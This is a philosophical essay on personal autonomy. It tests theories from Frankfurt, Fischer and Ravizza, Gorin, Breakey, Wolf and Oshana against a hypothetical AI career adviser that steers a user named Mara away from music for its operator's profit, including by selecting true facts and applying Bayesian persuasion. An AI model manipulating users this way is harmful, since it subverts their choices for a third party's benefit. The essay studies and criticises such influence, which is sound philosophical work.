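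I think the repairs that philosophers have tried so far can rule out the adviser's influence only by relying on a theory of manipulation. Without one, they count Mara's preference as her own. A theory of autonomy could rely on a separate account of manipulation, such as one based on the influencer's aims, and this would be circular only if that account defined manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy. But the account of manipulation would then largely determine whether Mara's preference was her own, and the answer would depend on facts about the adviser that she might never discover by reflecting on herself.

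Quante would give up the search for a complete list. He proposes that we presume people are autonomous unless someone gives a good enough reason for doubt in a particular case. This matches how people treat each other, and it lets us recognise new threats to autonomy as we learn about them. He says it also rests on trust. The adviser's scoring rule would be a good reason to doubt Mara's preference if anyone knew about it. Otherwise, her friends would see only someone who had changed her mind over two years and could explain why.

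### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Ammann approaches the problem from AI design. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, she claims that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. She doubts that the change itself is easy to judge, because people's standards of judgment change along with their values. This difficulty arises whether we ask Mara for a verdict before or after the change.

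Ammann's main examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's a mixture. She suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

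Mara could have closed the conversation on any evening, so in a weak sense she was always able to change course. But in the eighth month, when she became interested in teaching music, the adviser spent weeks talking her out of it. On a stronger reading of Ammann's condition, people can correct their course only if their attempts have a fair chance of succeeding, and Mara's didn't.

The stronger reading also handles small steps better than Christman's tests do, because it concerns whether Mara could have stopped at 25, not whether she approved of being there. An adviser might get round it by acting earlier, so that the interest in teaching never appears and there is no failed attempt to point to. One would then have to work out what would have happened if she had tried. The condition also needs some allowance for parents and teachers, who redirect children all the time. Ammann calls her account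 provisional and names parenting and education as the cases she wants to test it on.

Ammann argues that blocking legitimate change is also a harm, since people have an interest in being able to develop their values, and a society that kept them from trying would be authoritarian. On this view, an adviser should not simply hold Mara at 10. The harm can occur even if nobody wishes to control people. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of something we value narrows our attention until we stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Grades, for example, can narrow curiosity in this way. In one of her examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it optimises for the values he already has, he is less likely to come across anything that would change them.

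Readers on the forum raised several objections. One compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. If a person's present self and a better-informed future self would both endorse such a change, the lack of an exit seems a poor reason to forbid it. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but doubted that there is a single future self to consult. She accepted that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought that abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

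Another reader denied that people's basic values ought to change at all. On this view, an apparent change of values is usually a change in the means to some deeper end, though people often confuse the means with the end. If so, there is a fixed standard for judging what happened to Mara: whether the job serves what she wanted all along. But someone would have to find out what that was, and she is likely to discuss the question with her adviser.

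A third commenter observed that powerful people have long changed others' values for their own ends, and gave jingoism and the importance people attach to professional success as examples. Beyond what money and enjoyment of the work explain, the importance of professional success looked to the commenter like a desire that employers had installed. Ammann agreed, and added that nobody can stand outside such a history to judge whether a value change is legitimate. The idea that a sensible adult gives up music for a steady job existed long before Mara's adviser used it.

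## The view that responsiveness to reasons is enough, and steering by good reasons

In version B of Mara's story, the adviser gives her only true and relevant reasons, and she draws her own conclusions. Many people would call this the proper way to change someone's mind, and philosophers who base self-government on responsiveness to reasons can explain why.

### Why a responsive person is no puppet

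Mara would turn the job down if she learned that the firm was about to collapse, or if an orchestra offered her a permanent post. A puppet, by contrast, goes where the strings pull it, however good the reasons for going somewhere else. On this view, Mara's responsiveness to such reasons is most of what it takes for her to govern herself, and it matters much less who got her interested in the job.

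The view has an advantage over Frankfurt's, because a desire that no evidence would shift can still pass his test if the person is wholehearted about it. Buss and Westlund (2018), in *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, cite the philosopher Bernard Berofsky, who found wide agreement in psychology and psychiatry that inner states undermine autonomy when they persist regardless of experience and new information. If Mara acquired a responsive preference by mistake, or because somebody tricked her, she can still find out and drop it. The view also explains why good teaching doesn't threaten autonomy, since pupils would give up what they learned if they heard a better argument.

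John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most detailed version of this view. Theirs is a theory of moral responsibility, but Buss and Westlund read them as suggesting that people who aren't responsive to reasons don't really govern themselves. According to Fischer's (2006) summary in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, a person has "guidance control" of an action when it comes from their own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overpowering craving. To find out whether it is responsive, one imagines the same process operating when the reasons are different, and considers what the person would notice and do. The person needn't have been able to do otherwise in the actual situation. When Frankfurt's neuroscientist stands by but never intervenes, the man's own deliberation produces his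 choice, so he has guidance control of it.

The word "moderately" marks a compromise. If people had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for giving in to temptation. But if responding to a single odd reason were enough, almost anybody would pass. Fischer and Ravizza therefore separate recognising reasons from acting on them, and set a stricter standard for recognising them. A person's recognition of reasons must follow a pattern that an outside observer could understand, which rules out a climber who would call off an ascent for a forecast of 60 mph winds but not for 90 mph. It must also include some moral reasons and be at least minimally grounded in reality.

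Fischer and Ravizza require only a weak ability to act on reasons. Mele objected with the case of Fred, an agoraphobe who hasn't left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he seems to count as responsive. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that he is responsible for staying at home, though they wouldn't blame him for it. They say his urge is strong but not irresistible, whereas a person under significant direct manipulation is "like a marionette". Fischer later said he was open to a stricter condition. That would make no difference to Mara's case, because she responds to ordinary reasons in an ordinary way, and the adviser in version B doesn't need to interfere with that.

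### Taking ownership of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza don't themselves think responsiveness is enough. They imagine Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her strongly opposed to it. The new preferences respond to reasons, because she would support abortion if she came to recognise a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza say her choice may well track reasons and yet isn't hers, in a sense they find hard to specify. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom they were replying to, had considered a similar operation and was readier to accept the result. He thought one could criticise the surgeon and still hold that she had produced a responsible person.

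To explain what Mary lacks, Fischer and Ravizza add a condition of ownership. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which normally happens gradually as they grow up. It has three parts:

- They see that their choices have effects in the world.
- They accept that they are fair targets for attitudes such as respect and resentment because of how they choose.
- They hold this view of themselves on the basis of evidence, in an appropriate way.

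Fischer has since said he could give up the part about respect and resentment. Otherwise, a philosopher who argued himself out of believing in moral responsibility would no longer be morally responsible for his actions.

An influencer might try to get round the condition by installing the sense of ownership along with the preference. During the same operation, the surgeon could also give Mary the belief that she is in charge of her choices. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a belief implanted directly doesn't rest on evidence in the right way. That is a good reply to the surgery case, but an influencer can also supply the evidence. The adviser could truthfully remind Mara of the bookings she won by persistence and of how angry her bandmates get when she lets them down. Mara could then conclude for herself, correctly and for good reasons, that her choices matter and that people rightly hold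 her to them.

The adviser probably doesn't need to do this, because people take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, not for each choice separately, and Mara made ordinary deliberation her own years before she met the adviser. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that deliberation is a different mechanism when someone else controls what goes into it. They do say that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs have been "implanted through direct manipulation", but telling Mara what most musicians earn isn't implanting anything. They also admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms count as the same, and they don't require people to know everything about where their inputs came from. Such a requirement would be hard to defend, since nobody who reads a newspaper would meet it.

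Fischer leaves the same gap in his treatment of Plum, a man whom other agents control in different ways. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer counts Plum as responsible if the others designed him at the start of his life and then left him alone, but not if they manipulate him directly and immediately. Mara's adviser never leaves her alone, but it acts on her only by talking. *Selective Hard Compatibilism* raises the same worry about covert control in general, since such control needn't impair anyone's rational capacities.

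Fischer and Ravizza also allow that Mary might become responsible later, perhaps soon after the operation, if she finds out about it and accepts her new preferences. So an influencer who fails the ownership condition at first may only have to wait to pass it.

### Gorin's argument that good reasons can manipulate

The adviser in version B isn't manipulating Mara, according to the account of manipulation that Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes as dominant among philosophers. So that account, like a theory of responsiveness, gives no grounds for objecting to the adviser's influence. On this account, manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities, roughly the abilities to reason logically, to judge options by one's own values, to adjust to new information and to act on one's judgment. Gorin argues that the account is false by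 giving a counterexample to each of several increasingly generous readings of it.

**Bypassing.** On the simplest reading, a manipulator bypasses the target's reason, as Beth's brainwashers do. Gorin's counterexample is Jones, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about religion but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The voters infer that he is like them and take this as a reason to support him. Jones seems to manipulate them, but his plan depends on their ability to draw that inference.

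**Active interference.** Perhaps manipulators create states of mind that stop reason from working properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. The case of Dr Rasmussin counts against this. His ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he thinks is futile and doesn't intend to provide. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% don't. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it. He didn't create the bias that changed her mind, because she already had it.

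**Impeding reason's narrow purpose.** One can account for the Dr Rasmussin case by saying that manipulation stops reason from serving the target's ends, given what the target already believes and values. Gorin replies with the case of Jacques, who believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. Jacques's cousin James stands to inherit his money, so James presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects, accepts them and takes his own life. His reasoning served its purpose, given his beliefs and values.

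**Impeding reason's wide purpose.** The remaining possibility is that reason should guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. In that case, James subverts Jacques's reason by exploiting a mistake about what makes life worth living. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds a view of this kind. She says that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones and treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin notices a tension between these claims, because a good reason will sometimes work better than a bad one, and a manipulator who cares only about what works will then use the good one.

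Gorin gives two cases to show this. In *Trust Me*, a speaker plans to tell someone a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that the listener won't believe it without a great deal of trust, so the speaker spends the two months earning that trust. He gives sensible advice, makes sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check, and criticises other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if the listener later read the speaker's journal, they could reasonably conclude that the speaker had been manipulating them all along. Yet they had every reason to trust him, and his advice was good.

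In *Global Warming*, a candidate called Green is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win if she campaigns mainly on this, so she asks polling experts what voters care about most and adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these policies and wins. Then she pursues her environmental programme aggressively, though most of the people who voted for her oppose it. Gorin adds that the popular policies may even have been the right ones, in which case the voters did what they had good reason to do, and did it for those reasons.

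*Global Warming* is the less convincing case. Green's voters would surely have wanted to know that her real priority was a programme most of them opposed, so their reasoning lacked something important even if they were right about everything else. *Trust Me* avoids this difficulty because the lie never comes, although one could say that the speaker was only preparing to manipulate. Together, the cases make it hard to maintain that a person who offers only good reasons can't be manipulating anyone. (Gorin develops his own definition elsewhere.)

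They don't show that the resulting attitudes belong to someone else. In *Trust Me*, it would be strange to say that the listener's trust isn't really theirs. A defender of responsiveness can therefore accept Gorin's conclusion and reply that people are sometimes manipulated into attitudes that are their own. But the defender can then no longer clear the adviser of manipulation just by showing that the person's rationality was involved. Dennett (2012) had argued in *Erasmus* that influence isn't manipulative so long as it is. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, replied that his account was at best incomplete. Many factors implicitly influence people's reasoning and which reasons they end up endorsing, and others can adjust those factors while the reasoning goes on.

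### Leaving out the other side

The adviser adjusts what Mara hears. Breakey (2023) discusses this kind of influence in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* In one example, Anna is talking to Bob about abortion and wants to persuade him of her strongly pro-choice position. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but she deliberately leaves them out because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

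Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis and sincerely believes it is true and justified. The persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might count as important evidence against the thesis, and withholds it in case it misleads them. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Buyers don't expect a salesperson to list a car's faults, for example, but they might expect it of a best friend who sells cars.

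The adviser doesn't quite fit the definition, because it selects facts to bring clients to the firm, not because it is convinced that the job is best. That does little to defend the adviser, since Breakey allows that arguments outside the definition may be wrong for the same reasons, and Anna at least believes what she wants Bob to believe. Breakey excuses persuaders who have room only for the points they consider most important, but says the excuse weakens in long or repeated discussions. The adviser has two years, so it can't claim a lack of time.

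According to Breakey, Bob's new belief is fragile because he might abandon it if he learned the facts he is missing. The choices he bases on it are also less self-determined than they look, because Anna has substituted her judgment for his. A defender of responsiveness would see the fragility as a good sign, because it means Bob still changes his mind when the evidence changes. But this ability doesn't help him much if Anna is his main source of evidence.

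### How far selected facts can move a careful reasoner

Suppose that Mara wants to know whether she would be happier in the job than as a musician, and starts at even odds. There are ten relevant facts, each of which carries its weight independently of the others. Five of them double the odds in favour of the job and five halve them. If she hears all ten, the odds become

1 × 2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1,

so she is back where she started. If she hears only the favourable five, the odds become 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. The unfavourable five would have taken her to 1 to 32, or about 3%. By choosing how many of each to mention, the adviser can leave her at any of eleven levels of confidence between these extremes, and everything it tells her is true.

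The method works only because Mara gives each fact its proper weight. A person who ignored evidence would have stayed at even odds. Her mistake, if she makes one, is treating the five facts as though nobody had picked them. If she knew that there were ten facts and that the adviser would mention all the favourable ones and no others, she could infer that the missing five were unfavourable and return to even odds. But in version B she doesn't know the adviser's rule, and there are too many relevant facts for her to count the missing ones.

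*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that even a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how an influencer chose the evidence can be steered. In its example, a judge and a prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction exactly as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is above 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor wants. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses the investigation, but the judge knows its design and he must report the result honestly.

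If he chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. He does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | The judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

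Half of the defendants whose results point to guilt are guilty, so the judge is right to put the probability at 50%. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She also gains nothing from the investigation. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 out of every 100 defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70.

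The prosecutor's influence is limited because a perfect reasoner's beliefs, averaged over the possible results, must equal the belief she started with. If the judge starts at probability *p* and acts at a higher probability *t*, he can get her to act at most *p*/*t* of the time, which here is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict only a third of defendants. The prosecutor also has to know the judge's starting belief. If only 25% of defendants were guilty and the judge knew it, the same investigation would bring her to at most about 44%, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) looks for signals that work well for a prosecutor who doesn't know the probability of guilt. After two years of conversation, an adviser probably has a fair idea of what Mara already believes.

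An adviser could use the same method openly. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 30% chance that the job would suit her, and would take it if she thought the chance was at least 50%. The adviser admits that it wants her to take the job and proposes a trial week on an easy project with a friendly team. Everyone the job suits enjoys such a week, and so do three in seven of those it doesn't suit. Even if Mara knows all this, she now has a 60% chance of taking a job she would otherwise have turned down.

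But in the other 40% of cases the week goes badly, and she learns for certain that the job isn't for her. More trial weeks wouldn't get the adviser past 60%, because the limit applies to any series of tests whose design she knows. So if Mara reasons perfectly and understands how the adviser selects its evidence, the adviser can greatly improve its chances but can't guarantee the decision it wants. The ten facts give it much more control, but only over someone who doesn't allow for the selection. Mara is closer to that position in version B, because she might suspect that the adviser has an interest in her decision but doesn't know its selection rule, so she can't correct for it.

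### Whether it is enough that she has good reasons

The defender can accept both calculations and still say that Mara has good reasons for taking the job. Most musicians earn little, and that counts in favour of a salary whoever mentioned it and why. If a rival warns a sailor about a crack in her hull because he wants her out of the race, she has a good reason to stay ashore, and staying ashore is still her own decision. Parents, schools and newspapers also select what everybody hears. Mara can defend her choice, and she would reconsider it if a friend told her something new. If the critic is right that the preference isn't hers, it is unclear what she should have done differently, since she could hardly have ignored true and relevant facts.

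This answer works best when the evidence as a whole supports the choice. The sailor's case is persuasive because a cracked hull outweighs almost anything the rival might have left out. In the ten-fact example, each of the five facts Mara has heard is a good reason to prefer the job, but all ten together give her no more reason for her choice than against it, and she can't tell that from the five.

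Even if the job is best for her, the adviser wasn't aiming at that. If its operator's partner had been a music college, it would have picked different facts, and she would have responded to them just as sensibly.

A defender could take this into account by widening the mechanism to include whoever selects Mara's evidence. Mara and the adviser together don't respond well to reasons, because she would probably end up at the firm even if music were the better choice for her. Version B would therefore fail the wider test, though it passes the tests of her own responsiveness and sense of ownership. But many people whom no one has steered would fail it too, such as a villager who reasons carefully from the only newspaper she can get, when the paper's editor is merely careless. To avoid that result, the defender can keep the narrower test, say about Mara what Bratman said about the surgeon's patient,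 and direct any complaint at the adviser.

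## The view that the content of a person's values matters

The tests discussed so far set no limit on what a person may end up wanting, so they can give strange results. Metz, in *Unlearning Agency*, discusses several men in the Heaven's Gate cult who volunteered for castration because of their beliefs. If they approved of the choice, accepted how they had come to it and could explain their reasons, a procedural test might have to count it as their own. Philosophers who add a substantive condition think that approval can't make a worthless aim worthwhile, and that people who can't tell worthless aims from worthwhile ones aren't fully governing themselves. Such a condition would also limit which preferences an influencer could instill in a target and have count as the target's own.

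### Ruling out values, or requiring the ability to judge them

Strong versions of the view rule out certain values directly. The usual example is the philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Hill thinks she makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as an equal, while Susan Babbitt thinks her choice goes against her objective interests. Babbitt adds that even if the wife reasoned with full information and a vivid grasp of the consequences, she would still choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of how she sees herself.

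Weak versions of this view allow any choice, but require that the person be able to appreciate the reasons for and against it. Philosophers call this ability normative competence. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, illustrates the difference between strong and weak versions with Adam and Eve. A strong version might say that they are autonomous only if they don't eat the fruit of one tree. A weak version might say that they can be autonomous whether or not they eat it, as long as they can appreciate the reasons for and against doing so.

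Susan Wolf's best-known example of someone who lacks moral competence is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who grows up to share his father's values and rule as he did. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, explains that Wolf doesn't hold JoJo responsible for his cruelty, because his upbringing left him unable to know right from wrong or to correct his values. Nobody creates their own character from nothing, so JoJo's not having done so can't be what sets him apart from people who are responsible. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Wolf proposes that he lacks sanity, which includes the ability to see the world as it is. A person can have this ability without having controlled how they got it. Wolf appeals to what people ordinarily think about JoJo, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports experiments that don't seem to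 support her, so the case for requiring moral competence can't rest on this example alone.

Paul Benson's early version requires people to be able to apply the standards of those they live and work with, such as family, friends and colleagues, and doesn't depend on objective morality. But those standards may be the problem. Benson describes a successful student of eighteen who has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on her looks. She therefore spends a great deal of time and money on them, and she applies the industry's standard expertly.

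Benson later required a sense of self-worth instead. People must regard themselves as competent to answer for what they do, by standards they think others may fairly apply to them. His example is an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a physician, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the science he relies on, so she comes to agree and loses confidence in herself. Her reasoning is intact and she doesn't resist the process, so she could pass Christman's 1991 test, yet she no longer feels fit to direct her own life. In *Free Agency and Self-Esteem*, Allen tries to answer this case without any condition on content, by working out how self-esteem contributes to free agency.

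### Knutzen's case that authenticity is not enough

People usually treat an autonomous choice as a reason not to interfere, even when they know better than the person choosing. Knutzen argues that views without a substantive condition, which he calls formal, can't explain why. Frankfurt's and Christman's tests may show that a choice reveals what someone is like, but Knutzen thinks this kind of responsibility is too weak to give others a reason not to interfere while the person ruins their own life.

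Knutzen asks the reader to imagine meeting a precocious seven-year-old who is about to do something dangerous. A stranger would have a much better reason not to stop her if she were sensitive to what matters about the choice, such as how much she stands to lose, than if she had a settled outlook that was genuinely her own. He compares people who lack this sensitivity to blindfolded dart throwers, who deserve little credit or criticism for where their darts land.

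His second argument is about ignorance. Mele describes Connie, who chooses an investment plan while the company selling it systematically deceives her. Most people would say this makes her less autonomous. Suppose a smoker knows all the medical statistics but doesn't know that her own health gives her a reason to stop. She seems just as ignorant as a smoker who has never heard of the risks. Anyone who thinks ignorance of facts reduces autonomy therefore has to explain why ignorance of values doesn't.

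Knutzen also points out that people want to promote autonomy as well as respect it. Parents, for example, want their children to have good options and be able to appreciate them. It is less obvious why anyone should want to promote reflective approval for its own sake.

These arguments make it plausible that self-government needs some grasp of value. They are strongest against Frankfurt's view and weaker against Fischer and Ravizza's, which already requires people to recognise some moral reasons. But they don't show that someone with a good grasp of value has chosen for herself, and Knutzen treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for autonomy. He also grants that authenticity explains one important kind of respect. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, her wish carries weight, but less if somebody brainwashed her into it. Mara's friends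 want to show her this kind of respect by accepting her decision about music.

### How much this restricts the adviser

Suppose the adviser's operator had a partnership with a cult instead of a firm. A strong condition would rule out a desire for servitude, however happily Mara embraced it. A weak condition would detect much of the damage cults do in leading members to servitude, which according to Metz undermines or destroys their sense of self and their competence as agents. An influencer that left Mara's competence intact would have trouble keeping her in the cult, because she might notice what was wrong with it. Unlike Frankfurt's test, substantive conditions therefore give some protection against the worst outcomes.

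The real adviser can avoid a condition on content by steering only among the values it permits. Mara's new job, for example, is respectable. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, report that Wolf herself accepts what she calls Normative Pluralism, on which reason limits people's values without settling them completely. If the condition excluded everything below 5 and above 95 on Mara's scale from music to income, the adviser could still pick any point in between, and its target of 50 is far from both limits. A much narrower condition would leave the adviser less room, but it would also imply that a great many musicians and accountants don't have values of their own.

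In version A, Mara might still fail Wolf's requirement that responsible people appreciate whatever reasons there are for the options open to them. She has learned to treat her wish to play as nostalgia, so she may no longer see what is good about a life in music. If so, the adviser has damaged her competence in this one area. But Wolf doesn't require people to be aware of every reason, and the adviser could easily encourage Mara to think instead that music is a fine life which she has decided not to lead. She would then appreciate both options and still take the job.

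The adviser can also produce the signs of self-worth, and it has a motive to, because confident clients are probably more likely to keep their jobs. Over the two years it reminds Mara of difficult things she has handled well and encourages her to trust her judgment. By the end she will defend her decision to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection about Benson's student, who may feel fully competent to answer for herself by the standards of fashion. Mara's confidence needn't be fake, and may even be good for her. Benson's condition identifies people who have lost the sense that they can run their own lives, but someone can keep that sense while an influencer chooses the direction their life takes.

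Carolyn McLeod's version is harder to satisfy because it requires self-trust to be justified. People who overestimate their competence in a particular setting don't meet it. Mara arguably overestimates hers in version B, because she thinks she is weighing a fair sample of the facts. But her mistake can be identified only from the adviser's selection rule, so the condition depends here on a fact about the adviser. The villager who reasons carefully from one careless newspaper would also fail the condition.

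A more ambitious influencer could try to influence whoever assesses the content of a person's values. If the standards come from the people around Mara, as in Benson's early view, an adviser that also talks to her friends and future colleagues can shift those standards. A small shift could be enough, because the adviser only has to persuade them that sensible adults give up music, not that servitude is acceptable. Objective standards don't change with opinion, but people have to apply them, and a doctor or judge may consult the same adviser. Influencing all these people takes far more reach than steering one client, and independent assessors who disagree with each other would be hard to sway together. Fixing one approved set of values in advance would avoid relying on assessors, but it would create other problems once a system optimizes for that set.

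### When the influencer is right

If the adviser in version C is right that Mara will do well in the job, it can meet a condition on the content of her values without trying to.

Version C is particularly hard to object to on Wolf's theory. She thinks people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they couldn't. In her example, a swimmer sees every reason to save a drowning child and does so. According to Russell, Wolf thinks the ability to choose otherwise wouldn't make the swimmer any more free or responsible in a way worth wanting. Similarly, if the job is the right choice and Mara takes it for the reasons that make it right, it seems not to matter that the adviser would have corrected any other decision. Fischer and Ravizza argue that Wolf's asymmetry between praise and blame doesn't hold for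 a wider range of examples, but it isn't obvious that version C would fail their own test either.

Knutzen says in a footnote that misinformation reduces autonomy equally whatever its source, so Connie would be just as impaired if she had been misled by a fluke. He allows an exception where the manipulation is also a way of dominating someone. By the same reasoning, a good choice made with full competence would be just as autonomous if an adviser had arranged it. A critic who thinks that Mara has lost something in version C needs a different kind of condition. This one concerns what she values and how well she can judge it, and both may be excellent no matter who did the choosing.

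### Pluralism and paternalism

Conditions on content also cause problems when no influencer is involved. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they value the propriety and standing it gives them. A strong condition may imply that their choice isn't really theirs, and Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes. Weak conditions largely avoid this problem, since a competent person can choose seclusion, but someone still has to decide whether a woman who values seclusion fails to see something or simply disagrees.

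This view also raises the worry about paternalism again. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, cites Serene Khader's objection that substantive accounts invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kinds of lives.

Knutzen has several replies. Everyone above a threshold of competence, which may be quite low, can have the right to be left alone, including the right to choose badly. The state can decline to measure how competent people are above that threshold, a policy the philosopher Ian Carter calls opacity respect. Hospitals and other institutions can keep using simple procedural checks as proxies for competence, because officials make mistakes, disagree about values and may abuse their power. Finally, a theory of what autonomy is doesn't determine who may promote it.

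These replies do a lot to answer the charge of paternalism, but they also restore much of the influencer's ability to pass the test, which the condition had taken away. In practice, a hospital would set a low threshold, look no closer and rely on a procedural check as a proxy. The adviser can already get Mara through a check like that. An institution that examined her values closely enough to notice subtle steering would be doing what critics of substantive views fear.

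### Extending a procedural test over time

Walsh thinks a procedural test can detect the effects of an oppressive upbringing without judging anyone's values, if it is applied at many points in a person's life. Her test has two conditions. Competence means being able to make decisions reasonably well, without certain pathologies and without merely reflecting outside forces. Dialogical reflection, an idea she takes from Andrea Westlund, means being able to engage with other perspectives and answer for one's choices.

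Walsh's example is a young woman who chooses nursing at college. She weighs the alternatives and decides sensibly. Earlier, though, people praised her for looking after a sick sibling, a guidance counsellor recommended nursing, and most of the nurses she saw were women. These influences all pushed her toward nursing, and Walsh thinks they can make her choice less autonomous. The student might still come to choose nursing autonomously, knowing the alternatives.

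Applying this approach to Mara would mean examining the eighth month, when the adviser talked her out of teaching. That is an advantage over asking only what she thinks now. But Mara was able to reason well in the eighth month, and she could have discussed teaching with any friend who raised it. Walsh also says that a choice which meets both conditions at a given moment is autonomous then, so a suspicious past lowers the degree of autonomy but doesn't overturn the present result. She also admits that the approach depends on people's own assessment of those moments, and that oppressive socialisation may have distorted that assessment. Mara would be judging the eighth month by opinions she formed afterwards.

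The part of the test about the future is more useful. According to Walsh, someone may autonomously defer to a husband or a religious order only while she can still see that she could do otherwise. An adviser that made Mara forget that music was an option would fail. But the adviser in the example can let her remember that option, as long as she doesn't want it.

### Requiring two kinds of independence

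Rubel, Castro and Pham combine psychological and social requirements in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*. Procedural independence covers competence, rationality and some degree of authenticity. Substantive independence covers a person's circumstances: a range of attractive options, control over important parts of life, enough financial security, and freedom from misinformation and other people's arbitrary power. Despite its name, substantive independence isn't mainly a condition on the content of values, so it can accommodate most of the disagreements about how to live that cause problems for strong substantive views.

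The chapter treats a person's not being alienated from their values as evidence that they govern themselves. It treats alienation as evidence that they don't, though other facts could outweigh it. It therefore doesn't make authenticity necessary or sufficient for autonomy. Treating these facts as evidence fits Mara's case well, because her contentment is much weaker evidence once an influencer has worked to produce it.

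The account also gives a reason to worry about version B, where Mara passes tests of her own reasoning. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* holds that even a competent person lacks substantive independence in a "severely or deliberately constrained" information environment. The adviser deliberately controls which true facts Mara hears from it. It may not constrain her, though, because she can read what she likes and talk to as many musicians as she wants. If deliberate selection were enough, every teacher and newspaper editor would undermine people's autonomy. The requirement would distinguish the adviser from an editor more convincingly if it took into account how much Mara depends on each and how easily she could do without them.

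## The view that autonomy depends on relations with others

Mara's adviser can change what she wants, what she approves of and how she sees herself, but these changes don't alter the fact that she has spent two years taking career advice from a system whose operator profits from her decision. Some philosophers think facts of this kind are part of what autonomy is. If they are right, an influencer can't meet every requirement for autonomy just by changing someone's psychology.

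### Causing autonomy and being part of it

Hardly anyone disputes that relationships help cause autonomy. On a purely causal view, they matter only through their effects on the person, so someone who learned to reflect well despite growing up in a terrible household lacks nothing that autonomy requires.

On a constitutive view, relations with others are part of autonomy, so two people with identical minds can differ in how autonomous they are. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) borrows an example from Marina Oshana. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but one lives in a society that offers no way out of that life. A constitutive view can count her as less autonomous than the other.

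The adviser can already meet the causal view's requirement by keeping Mara's capacities in working order. A constitutive view requires something outside her head to be different.

### Oshana on power over one's own life

Oshana sets out three conditions in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). Autonomous people can oversee the decisions, activities and relationships central to their lives, are entitled to do so, and have the power to act on that ability. A dominated person therefore isn't autonomous, whatever they prefer. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes Oshana's contented slave, who freely chose bondage and whose master might never punish him. The slave still lives at his master's whim, so on Oshana's account he isn't autonomous. Conversely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana would count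 a competent, newly freed prisoner as autonomous even if he wanted to go back to prison.

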